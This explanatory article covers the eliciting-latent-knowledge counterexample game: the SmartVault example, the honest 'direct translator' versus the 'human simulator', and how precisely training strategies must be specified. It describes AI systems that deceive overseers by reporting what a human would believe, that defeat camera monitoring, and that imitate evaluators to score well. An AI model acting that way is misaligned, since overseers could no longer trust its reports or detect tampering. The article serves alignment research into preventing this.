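# How precisely a training strategy must be specified in the eliciting-latent-knowledge counterexample game

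## What is the counterexample game, and what does each side put forward?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people intend. The aim is to train a model to answer straightforward questions honestly whenever it knows the answer, even if no human could check it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

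Christiano and his co-authors work on the problem by playing a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy that should produce an honest model. The strategy consists of an architecture, a dataset, a loss (the number that training tries to make small) and an optimization procedure. The breaker then describes a possible world in which the same strategy produces a dishonest model. The game is played on paper, without training any models, so the builder has to be definite enough for the breaker to work out what the strategy would produce. One person can play both sides, and Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) describes much the same habit of alternating between inventing an algorithm and inventing a plausible story about how it fails.

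### The SmartVault

The running example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators (locks, motors and other moving parts). The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so an AI operates them. The core of that AI is the predictor, which takes in what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of vault actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge the predicted videos, another model learns to predict those judgments, and a search procedure looks for action sequences that lead to good-looking videos. Most of the sequences are too complicated for a person to follow step by step, so people can only judge their outcomes.

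Humans judge whether the diamond is safe by looking at the camera feed, so a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, looks just as good to them as a plan that stops the thief. Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible, but they do not want to depend on it, because a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that defeats every sensor at once. An owner who has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system is also already in a bad position. Sending a person inside to look does not solve the problem, since that person is one more sensor. In the scenario that worries Christiano and colleagues most, the vault incapacitates the visitor and writes the visitor's report itself.

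Still, the predictor contains the missing information. Suppose it correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a thief puts a screen in front of the lens. Its internal computation must track the thief and the screen to get this right. In this sense the predictor "knows" about the theft. If the owner could ask it "Is the diamond in the room?" and get a truthful "no", the owner could reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

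To get that answer, the builder adds a second output "head", called the reporter, to the predictor's network. The reporter shares the computation that the predictor uses to infer what is happening, and it takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. The only difficulty is training it to answer honestly.

### One round with the baseline strategy

Christiano and colleagues' baseline strategy is to train the reporter only on questions that humans can answer with confidence. A weak AI runs the vault for a while, so any tampering is clumsy and easy to spot. People watch the footage and answer questions about it, and the builder trains the reporter to give the same answers. The builder hopes that a reporter that answers the easy questions correctly will keep answering honestly when the questions get hard. This hope is reasonable because the predictor already has an understanding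 of the scene, and translating that understanding into words looks like the most natural way to answer.

The breaker replies with a test case, a hypothetical world described only in the details that matter. In this one, the predictor and the humans both reason using Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. Each variable has a rule that gives the probability of each of its values, given the values of the variables pointing to it. Together, these rules determine the probability of any full set of values for the variables. Inference means fixing the observed variables and computing the probabilities of the others' values.

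The predictor takes the first part of the video and the planned actions as given, infers the rest of its net, and reads the second part of the video from it. A human who labels the data sees both parts of the video and the actions, and infers the rest of a different net, built from human concepts. In Christiano and colleagues' example, the human net has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net instead has a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

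The builder can now say which reporter the strategy should produce, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator. This reporter should go through the predictor's points, find the diamond, check which of the human options covers the diamond's position, and set the human variable to that option. It should do the same for the other human concepts and use the resulting values to answer questions.

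The breaker describes a rival reporter called the human simulator. It takes only the actions and the video, including the predicted second part, from the predictor's net, then runs the human's own inference on them and reports what a human would have concluded. The table shows how the two reporters would answer "Is the diamond in the room?" in four cases.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
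|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops a thief | The diamond on its pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and tampers clumsily with the camera | Obvious signs of tampering and theft | No | No | Yes |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | A diamond on the pedestal | No | Yes | No |

The two reporters give different answers only in the last row, and the builder cannot include that row in the data because nobody watching the video could label it correctly. In every case in the data, the human is confident and right, so the human's belief matches the truth. The loss adds up the reporter's errors over those cases. Neither reporter makes any, so their losses are identical, and adding more examples of the same kind would not change that.

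Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a network's parameters little by little in whatever direction lowers the loss. Christiano and colleagues do not claim that it would find the human simulator, only that it is not obvious which reporter it would find. They consider that enough to defeat the training strategy, because using a human simulator as the vault's reporter would again favor plans that fool the camera.

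Human error would make things worse. If a labeler mistakes a fake for the real diamond, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and the direct translator is penalized for being right. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such errors aside. They see several ways to reduce error rates, and they note that a reporter that needs only 10,000 examples can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. The tie between the two reporters remains even when every label is correct, so it is the better problem to start with.

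The breaker wins only if the model understands the question, its answer is unambiguously wrong, and it knows the answer is wrong. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake meets all three conditions. A model that can predict how people talk about diamonds and rooms understands what the owner is asking, the real diamond has plainly left the room, and the predictor relies on the fake to forecast the picture. Replacing the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years would be a much weaker counterexample, because people could reasonably disagree about whether the diamond had been stolen.

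The names of the two reporters are still in use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) explains ELK using the same pair. It cites experiments in which signals inside a language model predicted whether a claim was true even when the model's text was misleading. These experiments support the premise that a network can hold knowledge it does not express, but they don't show which reporter a given training strategy would find. ARC now concentrates on a different approach, which uses a network's internal workings instead of samples of its output to estimate how often it will misbehave.

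### The five steps of a round

The exchange over the baseline followed a fixed order, which Christiano and colleagues set out as five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case in which the strategy might fail.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy should produce in that test case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead.
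5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible. This can mean asking for more detail and finding a contradiction in it, or arguing that training would arrive at the good reporter after all.

A counterexample consists of a test case and a bad reporter. If the builder wins the argument in step 5, the breaker returns to step 2 to find another counterexample. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new strategy, though in practice the builder can often revise the desired reporter first, sometimes by borrowing an idea from the bad one. The game ends when either the builder has a strategy that nobody can break on paper, which is then ready for experiments, or the breaker has a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of and makes people doubt that ELK is possible at all.

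### What the builder has to supply

An appendix to the ELK report states the builder's task more formally. It starts from the unaligned benchmark, an ordinary system with no honesty training. The benchmark consists of an architecture M with parameters θ, a loss function L(M_θ), and an optimization algorithm that selects parameters θ* to make the loss small. In the vault example, M is the predictor, and L measures how far its predictions are from what the camera records.

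Given these, the builder must supply a modified architecture, M⁺, and a modified training procedure for it that uses a similar amount of computation. M⁺ has the same inputs and outputs as M, except that after producing all its other outputs it can answer a question Q in natural language. The training procedure might minimize a new loss L⁺ from the beginning, or train the ordinary model first and then fine-tune it with a new loss.

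Christiano and colleagues then judge the trained M⁺ by how it behaves:

- It runs in about the same time as the benchmark.
- When nobody asks it a question, its loss is close to L(M_θ*), the loss of the benchmark.
- When someone asks Q, it does not give an answer A that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than some other answer A′.

Only the last requirement concerns honesty. The other two are there because if an honest vault were much slower or much worse at guarding diamonds than an ordinary one, somebody would have a strong incentive to build the ordinary one. The baseline strategy fails only the honesty requirement. It does well on the other two because its M⁺ is the predictor with a reporter attached and its training procedure is some fine-tuning on human answers, neither of which adds much overhead.

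The limit on computation also rules out some otherwise attractive fixes. With unlimited computation, the builder could perhaps teach the humans everything the predictor has learned, so that they could label every case correctly. Under the rules, however, helping the humans can take only roughly as much computation as the benchmark.

### Better data, or a penalty

After losing with the baseline, the builder can try to improve the data. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the footage, since whoever planned the trick knows what really happened. The breaker answers with a reporter that reasons as well as anyone could within human concepts. It catches every trick a human operator could devise but misses tricks that depend on physics no human understands. The builder can then use AI assistants to teach the humans more physics. But gradient descent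 may learn such regularities far more efficiently than any process resembling science can explain them, in which case the builder runs out of resources before the humans understand enough.

The builder's last move along this line is to have the humans adopt whichever Bayes net predicts the videos best, however strange it is. The breaker replies with ontology mismatch, a difference between the predictor's concepts and human ones. The best net may contain no variable that means "diamond" or "robber", so a human reasoning with it could predict pixels but not say whether the diamond is safe. The standard example is an AI that models the world as atoms while its overseers think in solid objects. Christiano and colleagues find this example useful but don't consider it very likely. They worry more about messy mismatches, where people would not recognize the AI's concepts as abstractions.

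That leaves the loss function. A regularizer is a penalty that depends on a model's structure or on the computation it performs, and not only on its answers. Machine learning uses regularizers routinely to discourage needlessly complicated models, and Christiano and colleagues count on ordinary ones to exclude silly reporters, such as one that answers correctly except in the year 2022, when it says "banana". For ELK, the builder adds the penalty to the loss:

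total loss = question-answering loss + λ × penalty

Here λ is a positive number that weights the penalty; the pseudocode in the ELK report uses 0.1. With error-free data, the direct translator and the human simulator tie on the first term, so whichever has the smaller penalty has the smaller total, however small λ is. The builder therefore needs a penalty that is lower for the direct translator in every test case the breaker can construct. Complexity is a natural candidate, because the human simulator must contain a whole model of how humans reason, while the direct translator only needs to specify where each human concept sits in the predictor's net. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for new strategies, said that better data alone would probably not be enough and that the loss would likely need a structural term of this kind.

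### Why one failure is enough

A strategy must work in literally every test case. ARC considers the worst case, so a single plausible test case defeats a strategy, however unlikely that case is. The builder therefore cannot reply that real predictors are probably not Bayes nets. If a predictor could work that way, the strategy has to handle it.

Christiano and colleagues want strategies that keep working however far developers scale up their models and whatever those models learn, partly because they fear a sudden failure. A method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people might work well up to roughly human-level ability and then fail soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to develop a replacement.

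The worst-case standard also makes the research quicker. Christiano argues in *My research methodology* that it is often easier to think of one story about how an algorithm fails than to work out how it behaves in practice. Researchers can focus on simple, extreme examples, since a worst-case strategy has to handle those too, and they need not guess what future AI will look like or how fast it will arrive. Someone could accept this argument about research speed without sharing the fear of sudden breakdown. Buck Shlegeris complains in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that people often conflate the different reasons for assuming the worst.

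A drawback of the game is that it rejects strategies that might have worked on every system anyone ever builds. Christiano and colleagues concede that the failures they study may never arise. Christiano expects practical work to outweigh theoretical work by orders of magnitude even if the theory succeeds, and in 2021 he thought there was about an even chance that there would be no more big theoretical insights. He also put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50 percent.

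## How exactly must the builder state a training strategy?

One failing test case is enough to defeat a strategy, so the players have to agree on what counts as one strategy. An idea like "only label the cases people are confident about" covers many possible training runs, with different networks, questions and loss functions. Christiano and colleagues let the builder start with the general idea, and the breaker looks for a counterexample that defeats every version of it. If the breaker has trouble finding one, the builder fills in details, which gives the breaker a narrower target. Most details never have to be specified, because the counterexample doesn't depend on them.

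Both players must be able to get more precise if the argument requires it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to an informal proof, where mathematicians skip steps they expect they can write out in full, and the proof is sound only if they can. Similarly, if the breaker tries and fails to make a vague counterexample precise, Christiano and colleagues take that as a sign that they trusted their intuitions too far.

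### Defeating a whole category

To defeat a whole category of strategies at once, the breaker needs a weakness that they all share. In the labeling idea, every label comes from a person who has seen only the video and the actions. Whatever network the builder uses and whatever questions people answer, a reporter that predicts this person's answers will fit the labels perfectly. The breaker can therefore describe this reporter, the human simulator, without knowing anything else about the strategy. The builder can still avoid this counterexample by adding something the idea doesn't mention, such as a penalty that favors the direct translator, but the new strategy belongs to a different category, and the builder has to say what the penalty is.

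The breaker can also defeat a whole category of strategies by granting the builder the best version of it. For example, several research programs would use AI assistants to teach the humans more. In one, debate, two AI systems argue and a person judges. In another, iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions by handing parts of them to AI helpers. Nobody had fully specified these programs in 2021, but Christiano and colleagues assume that they work, so that the assistants are honest and do science as well as their computing budget allows. No real version would do better than this assumed one, so the counterexample about the efficiency of gradient descent applies to every version. The builder could still argue that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can.

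### Why a vague builder never has to lose

Sometimes every member of a category fails, but no single test case defeats them all. The difference is in the order of the claims:

- **A solution:** there is a strategy that works in every test case.
- **Defeat by a single test case:** there is a test case in which every strategy in the category fails.
- **Defeat one by one:** for every strategy in the category, there is a test case in which it fails.

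If a single test case defeats every strategy in a category, then each strategy has a test case that defeats it. The converse doesn't hold, because different strategies may fail on different test cases. Either result is enough to show that the category contains no solution.

An invented example shows how a vague builder can exploit the gap. Suppose the builder's whole proposal is "train the reporter with labels from a second witness". The witness could be a scale under the pedestal or a jeweler who examines the stone. Thieves have one fake that weighs exactly the right amount but would not fool a jeweler, and another that would fool any jeweler but is too heavy. Suppose also that no fake can pass both checks. For either choice of witness, the breaker's bad reporter gives the answer that the witness's check would support. The table shows its answers to "Is the diamond in the room?" when the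 true answer is no.

| Source of the labels | The fake with the right weight | The fake that fools a jeweler |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Yes (wrong) | No (right) |
| Jeweler | No (right) | Yes (wrong) |

Both strategies fail in the worst case. But if the breaker describes the fake with the right weight, the builder can claim to have meant the jeweler, and if the breaker describes the other fake, the builder can claim to have meant the scale. The builder can keep switching like this until required to choose. Choosing may also lead to a better strategy. The builder could decide to use both witnesses and trust a "yes" only when they agree, which catches both fakes. The breaker would then have to find something that gets past both, such as a bribe for the jeweler.

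Computer scientists use the same pattern to generate programs automatically, as one reader pointed out in a comment on Christiano's *My research methodology*. A search procedure proposes a program, a checker looks for an input that makes the program fail, and the next program has to handle every failing input found so far. The checker can't start until it has a particular program.

### The baseline at three levels of detail

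The baseline strategy shows how much the builder can leave out. Christiano and colleagues sum it up in a question, "Maybe we could only label data points we're confident about?" That is enough for the breaker to see that the human simulator would fit the labels.

A one-paragraph description adds that a weak AI runs the vault while people collect the data, and that the reporter is a second head on the predictor's network. With these details, the breaker can say which part of the predictor's computation the reporter would read. But the description still leaves out what form that computation takes and how a person turns an answer into a loss.

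An appendix to the ELK report answers both questions in pseudocode, which is a program written for people to read. It makes the predictor a variational autoencoder, a type of network that learns to summarize a situation as a list of numbers, here called z. One draw of z amounts to one account of what is going on in the vault. The predictor has three functions, which share the parameters θ:

- `prediction` takes the first part of the video and the actions, and returns a probability distribution over z. Call it p. It represents what the model expects to happen.
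- `posterior` takes the same inputs plus the second part of the video, and returns another distribution over z. Call it q. It represents what the model thinks did happen.
- `observation` takes one value of z and returns a probability distribution over the second part of the video.

The predictor's loss goes through these steps:

1. Draw an example from the data, consisting of the first part of the video, the actions and the second part.
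2. Compute p.
3. Compute q.
4. Measure how far apart p and q are, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical.
5. Draw a value of z, run `observation` on it, and take the logarithm of the probability it gives to the real second part of the video.
6. Return the divergence minus that logarithm.

Christiano and colleagues describe this as optimizing the standard variational lower bound. Its usual form is

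log P(second part | first part, actions) ≥ E_q[log P(second part | z)] − KL(q ‖ p)

where E_q means the average over values of z drawn from q, and KL(q ‖ p) is the sum over z of q(z) log(q(z)/p(z)). Raising the right-hand side pushes the model to give the real video a high probability, while keeping what it thinks happened close to what it expected.

The reporter's loss is shorter. It draws an example from the data, and a person supplies a question about it that they think has a clear answer. The loss function then draws z from q and passes the question and z to the reporter. The person grades the reporter's answer, and a good answer gets a loss of zero.

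This level of detail reveals several things that the paragraph hid, including one about grading. Elsewhere in the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing an answer only if it is unambiguously worse than some alternative, so that an honest reporter loses nothing by wording its answer differently from a person. This does not work when the reporter answers in probabilities. If the reporter gives a 10 percent chance that the diamond stays in the room, and it does stay, the answer was not unambiguously wrong. In the pseudocode, each z is one definite account in which the diamond either is in the room or isn't, so the reporter can answer yes or no.

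The pseudocode also shows that z comes from different distributions in training and in use. During training, z comes from q, which depends on the outcome. When the vault is choosing a plan, the outcome hasn't happened yet, so z has to come from p. And because the reporter receives only the question and z, the breaker's human simulator needs a small change. It can get the second part of the video by running `observation` on z, but it has to recover the first part and the actions from z too. The breaker can choose a test case in which z records them, and the human simulator then ties with the direct translator again.

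Christiano and colleagues say the broad picture stays the same whatever the details. They find some of their later proposals significantly more plausible when the code separates working out what happened from drawing the video, but they believe essentially the same counterexamples apply.

### Slips in the pseudocode

Anyone who ran this loss exactly as written would get a different model from the one the text describes. Step 4 calls the divergence function on p with q as the argument, which by the usual convention gives KL(p ‖ q) instead of KL(q ‖ p). Step 5 draws z from p, while the standard bound draws it from q.

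Drawing z from p has a large effect because q then appears only in the divergence. Training can reduce the divergence to zero by making q copy p, and nothing rewards q for using the second part of the video. In another invented example, a thief comes half the time, and when he does, the camera shows an empty pedestal. One model uses z to record whether the thief came. Its p gives each possibility probability one half, its q gives the correct one probability one, and its `observation` gives the matching picture probability one. The other model records nothing about the thief in z, and its `observation` gives each picture probability one half.

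| Loss | z records whether the thief came | z records nothing about the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bound | log 2 ≈ 0.69 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| As written in the pseudocode | Infinite | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |

For the model that records the thief, the standard loss is just the divergence, because the picture is certain once z is known. With the loss as written, half the draws from p give the wrong account, and `observation` then assigns the real picture a probability of zero. The reversed divergence would be infinite even by itself, because q assigns zero probability to something that p allows.

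A reporter reading the uninformative z would have to guess whether the diamond was still there, because z would contain no information about the theft for even an honest reporter to pass on. The direct translator and the human simulator would still tie, but both would be wrong about half the time, so neither would fit the labels. A breaker could object that such a reporter is useless, but the builder would correct the two terms. The text beside the code makes the intention clear, since it names the standard bound and describes q as what the model thinks happened after seeing the outcome.

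Correcting the typos would not close the gap shown in the top row of the table. Even the standard loss doesn't force z to record the thief, because a flexible `observation` can represent the uncertainty by itself. A builder who needs the knowledge to be in z would have to add something, such as a limit on what `observation` can do, and the breaker is entitled to ask for this kind of detail.

Another slip occurs in a test case set in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. The function for human reasoning starts from `predictor_prior`, the AI's beliefs, and never uses `human_prior`. Taken literally, this makes the human reason about cells instead of objects, but the example is about the difference between the two. The code looks like Python, but the line that sets the penalty weight is invalid Python because `lambda` is a reserved word. Several functions contain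 only a comment describing what they should return, and two of them represent a human.

A strategy is precise enough for this game if a careful reader can work out which reporters would get a low loss. It doesn't have to run, so mistakes can go unnoticed, such as the faulty sampling, which a test run might have exposed. These mistakes don't weaken the argument about the baseline, which relies on the labels and not on the exact form of the predictor's loss. They would matter far more for a strategy whose advantage over the human simulator came from the difference between p and q.

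### Where the rule came from

Christiano already worked this way before the ELK report. In *My research methodology* he explains that when he can't break a class of algorithms, he tries to tell a story about how the whole class would fail. If he can't find one, he adds details to the algorithm, because concrete algorithms are easier to break. An algorithm that survives even when it is precise is ready to implement, and he regards implementing it as the last step in making it precise. Christiano and colleagues call the two methods essentially the same, except that the ELK version focuses on algorithms that train a reporter.

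They also name an older related work, Arbital's *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, wrote in 2015. It defends predicting alignment problems before they appear. Its main argument is that watching an AI's early behavior would miss problems that appear only once it is more capable, which resembles ARC's worry about sudden failure. If even one of the predicted failures of this kind is real, researchers have to anticipate it.

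Yudkowsky's method doesn't require anyone to write down a proposed algorithm or describe in detail the world in which it fails. An unsigned comment on Arbital complains about this, saying that nobody had clearly described an AI that would fail because of our poor understanding of self-referential reasoning, one of the problems then under discussion. Such a description would support the claim that the problem is critical and help determine what the problem is. The ELK game requires the breaker to provide this kind of description.

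Christiano and colleagues list other differences. They care more about the day-to-day process of research than about the philosophy behind it, and they accept stranger counterexamples if they are plausible. They also don't claim that aligning powerful AI requires their method. For them, it has the role that proof has in theoretical fields and experiment has in empirical ones.

### Can the rule replace proof or experiment?

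Many machine learning researchers told Christiano and colleagues that theoretical work on alignment lacks good feedback, so people can be wrong for years without finding out. Christiano and colleagues share much of this concern, but they argue that the game supplies feedback because they only work with strategies and counterexamples that they believe they could make precise. They say that, as a result, they very rarely get stuck on whether a strategy "really solves the problem". If they try to make an idea more precise and can't, they count that as a failure to learn from.

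One comment on *My research methodology* set a stricter standard than believing that an idea could be made precise. Under that standard, an ordinary machine learning engineer must be able to write a skeleton of the code right now. The baseline would pass despite its mistakes, but the slogan alone would not.

Christiano admits that the comparison with proof is also imperfect. A theorist who claims that an algorithm is slow on a certain graph can list every point and line in it, but nobody can list everything in a story about the world. Christiano thinks this is usually a difference of degree, because theorists rarely write out the whole graph either. He notes that modern cryptography began with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret, and the exact definitions came later.

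Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, tested the method with a deliberately general story in which developers can't fully control what an AI learns, so it does something unsafe in a situation they didn't foresee. That story fits every proposal, so if it counted, no builder could win. Christiano replied that he would press for details, such as what the model learned and why that leads to disaster. He accepts a story as plausible only if there is a plausible way to fill in everything else, but he presses a limited number of times before giving in. Shah answered that he couldn't reproduce this judgment. Two careful players of this game could stop asking for details at different points, whereas I wouldn't expect two mathematicians to disagree for long about whether a proof has a gap.

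*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a 2022 essay, holds that the right amount of precision increases during play, with plans and objections starting out informal and becoming formal later. If the breaker can raise only a fiddly technical objection to an informal plan, that is a good sign, because a breaker who thought the whole plan was doomed should have given a broader counterexample. The essay also advises against demanding exact statements while researchers are still confused about the main concepts, because an informal statement leaves room for several ways of formalizing it. Christiano and colleagues' order of play fits this advice, since the builder adds details only when the breaker can't win without them.

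In a comment on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, TurnTrout raised a more serious objection, which applies most directly to defeating whole categories of strategies. Suppose a developer rewards an AI for approaching a diamond. A breaker points out that the AI might learn to care about the reward process instead, and people conclude that basic reinforcement learning won't work. TurnTrout would rather ask which training settings make that outcome more or less likely, and thinks experiments could answer much of this. Researchers who abandon the simple approach early may end up with contorted schemes and lose touch with the real problem.

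The essay's author replied that the builder is free to make this argument, and that players should return to ideas they gave up on when other ideas stall. The precision rule helps here because once the builder names particular settings, the breaker must show that those settings fail. But experiments can only show how the settings behave in the systems people test, while the worst-case standard requires them to work in every plausible system. TurnTrout is therefore partly objecting to that standard, and more precision won't answer that objection.

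In one case from ARC's later work, more detail changed the argument. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argued that explaining a neural network's behavior requires "capacity allocation", roughly a way to divide limited explanatory effort among the things that need explaining, and that nobody knew how to do it. A later reply says that ARC had no clear view in 2025, and that its plan has since become much more concrete and doesn't seem to need anything like capacity allocation. ARC also reports that work on concrete technical problems clarified its larger philosophical picture, which led to more technical progress. These are researchers' accounts of their own work, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with a group that worked without precise problems.

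## What may be idealized or left undefined?

Even after a builder had specified the network, the data and the loss, nobody in 2021 knew how to work out which reporter gradient descent would find. Christiano and his co-authors let the breaker choose the result, which can be any plausible reporter that scores as well as the honest one. In return, they let the builder assume things nobody has, such as AI assistants that work as hoped and people who never mislabel an example. Some words in the problem statement, including "know", have no exact definition.

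### Training may find any reporter that fits

In the comments on ARC's announcement of its prize contest, readers tested how much freedom the breaker has. One reader proposed training the reporter against increasingly strong evaluators, H_1 through H_100, with H_100 representing human-level judgment. If the reporter learned to say whatever H_1 would believe, the trainer would punish it severely and bring in H_2. The reader hoped that after enough rounds the reporter would learn never to deceive anyone.

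The person who answered pointed out that the reporter, after seeing the evaluators improve a few times, might instead learn to go straight to answering as H_100 would. That would earn a perfect score, because no training example comes from a judge better than H_100. But the reporter would give wrong answers whenever the predictor had information that H_100 lacked.

The reader objected that the reporter would never see H_100's judgments, and specified the proposal exactly to show this. Each example has a label from H_1, who is wrong about 10 percent of the time. The trainer also has H_100's label, which is always right in the training data. The reporter sees only the video, the actions and H_1's label, and the trainer rewards it as follows.

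| H_1's label | Reporter agrees with H_1 | Reporter disagrees with H_1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1000 |
| Wrong | −1000 | 10 |

A reporter that simulates H_1 averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1000) = −99.1 per example. An honest reporter that knows what happened (the direct translator) averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. A reporter that simulates H_100 also averages 1.9, because H_100 is right in every example. The rewards rule out the H_1 simulator, but they don't separate the H_100 simulator from the direct translator.

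The reader still wanted to know how the reporter could learn to simulate a judge it had never observed. The respondent answered that the breaker may suppose gradient descent found this ability easier to build than direct translation. The respondent pictured training as drawing possible reporters at random from a giant barrel, rejecting any that score less than perfectly, and keeping the first one that passes. The respondent admitted that gradient descent doesn't work this way, but the builder has to give a convincing argument that it would avoid the bad reporter. The builder can't do this just by saying that the reporter never saw H_100's judgments, because the honest reporter also has to translate the predictor's concepts without being shown how.

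ARC calls the general form of this move "get what you train for". Whatever loss the builder proposes, the breaker looks for a world in which the model chooses its answers to make that loss small. ARC lets the builder reply either by arguing that training wouldn't realistically produce such a model, perhaps because a regularizer penalizes it, or by showing that the strategy works even if the model is deliberately working out how to get a low loss.

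### Limits on the breaker

If the breaker could use the barrel without restriction, no builder could win. Suppose the training data doesn't cover 20 yes-or-no questions. Of the 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, only one is entirely correct. If the barrel held one reporter for each set, the chance of drawing the fully honest one would be less than one in a million, however good the data was.

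Christiano and colleagues exclude absurd reporters, such as one that says "banana" in 2022, because realistic regularization should eliminate them even though data collected in 2021 could not expose them. They say that any hope of good answers outside the training data depends on regularization or on some assumption about what gradient descent tends to learn. Two common forms of regularization are early stopping, which ends training before the model fits every quirk of the data, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

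The human simulator is a more reasonable choice because it follows one procedure on every input, with no arbitrary exceptions. A predictor that forecasts human behavior also needs a good model of how people think, which the reporter could reuse. Christiano and colleagues don't rely on this reuse and let the breaker assume that the reporter builds its own model of people, because preventing reuse wouldn't stop it from doing so.

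The breaker also can't give the reporter unlimited computing power. One version of the bad reporter did perfect inference in the human's Bayes net, which is not feasible. For example, if one person encrypts a message, a second person with exactly the same concepts could need exponentially long to recover it. Christiano and colleagues replace this reporter with one that does the best inference it can. It sometimes fails to notice a trick by the human operator, but in their account only when the predictor has missed it too. The direct translator is then also wrong, so the two reporters still do equally well.

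### Can this breaker lose?

The reader who proposed the evaluators replied to the barrel argument by joking that ARC could make the rules of its own game. But the breaker does seem to have too much freedom if the builder must disprove every suspicion about training.

Another participant in the comments on ARC's announcement answered that this counterexample doesn't need unusually pessimistic assumptions. If the trainer shows the reporter H_1 for a while and then punishes it for failing to match H_2, the reporter will probably learn to imitate H_2. After a few more rounds it might look ahead, imitating H_5 and later H_10. Even if it eventually searches for something that will never fail, imitating H_100 fits that description as well as honesty does, and the players have assumed that H_100 is easier to learn. The participant had thought about this kind of approach a fair amount and would naturally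 start with it in the real world, but was frustrated at not finding a version that worked in the game.

The reader then tried to make the final judge harder to simulate. On each example, the trainer would reward the reporter for matching a random committee of 50 experts from a pool of 100. There are about 10^29 such committees, too many to simulate one by one. But if every label is right, every committee gives the same answer, and a reporter that simulates the whole pool scores as well as an honest one. The reader conceded that randomization could fail in the worst case, but hoped someone could prove that training was exponentially unlikely to produce a simulator of the whole pool. Such a proof would be the kind of argument the breaker had asked for.

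The builder can also win by breaking the tie. The same reader suggested giving the reporter a blurred video while people label the examples from a sharp one. The reporter answers with a probability p that the diamond is in the room, and its loss is −log p if the diamond is there and −log(1 − p) if it isn't. In an invented case, the diamond is there 90 percent of the time. The predictor can tell this from the blurred video, but a person watching it would say 60 percent.

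| Reporter | Its answer | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly reports the predictor's estimate | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| Simulates a person with the blurred video | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Estimates what a person with the sharp video would say | 0.9 | 0.33 |

The ordinary human simulator now loses, and the breaker can't save it by appealing to the barrel. The reporter in the last row still ties with the honest one, because people label these examples correctly from the sharp video. This kind of reporter, which the participant who had answered the evaluator proposal described when discussing an earlier version of the idea, would fail on a fake good enough to fool someone watching the sharp video. The breaker can therefore still defeat the proposal, but only with a new bad reporter that matches the honest one's score. If no plausible reporter could do that, the breaker would lose. Christiano and colleagues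 admit they can't rule this out for penalties on computation, where a cleverly chosen dataset might give the direct translator a large enough advantage.

### Assistants that work and people who make no mistakes

The assumptions that help the builder are just as unrealistic. Debate and iterated amplification try to keep AI assistants safe by training them only on tasks that people can keep breaking into smaller pieces until a person can check each one directly. Christiano and colleagues let the builder assume that this works, although they warn that it may not be possible. Christiano had looked for obstacles to these methods and thought the most severe ones would remain even in the best case.

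They are just as generous to imitative generalization, the method by which people would adopt the Bayes net that predicts best. It considers possible changes to the human's net, learns how a person with AI assistants would predict after adopting each change, and searches for the change that leads to the best predictions. It also penalizes changes that people find improbable. If Z is a proposed change, the search looks for the Z with the highest value of

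log P(Z) + Σ log P(outcome | situation, Z)

where both probabilities are human judgments and the sum runs over the training examples. The number of possible changes is enormous, and a single change may be too large for a person to read. Christiano and colleagues call the method even more speculative than debate or amplification, but they assume that it finds the best net the computing budget allows. The breaker's reply, that this net may contain no variable for "diamond", applies even then.

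These assumptions make a counterexample stronger because the builder can't blame the failure on poor engineering. But a strategy that survives the game only because its assistants are perfect isn't yet a solution, since someone still has to build those assistants.

The assumption that every label is correct works in the same way, since errors would only favor the human simulator.

The more data the reporter needs, the rarer errors would have to be in practice. Christiano and colleagues give one case with 10,000 examples and another with a billion. The table shows the expected number of errors, which is the error rate times the number of examples, and the chance of having no errors if they occur independently.

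| Training examples | Error rate | Expected errors | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 37% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 0.1 | 90% |

Christiano and colleagues think an error rate of one in a billion might be achievable with realistic care, but checking every example that carefully could cost too much. They suggest training an AI critic to point out how a person's answer might be wrong, so that the person can decline to judge doubtful cases, as long as enough clear ones remain. They also suggest measuring how strongly each example affects the reporter's answers and rechecking or discarding the few with an outsized effect.

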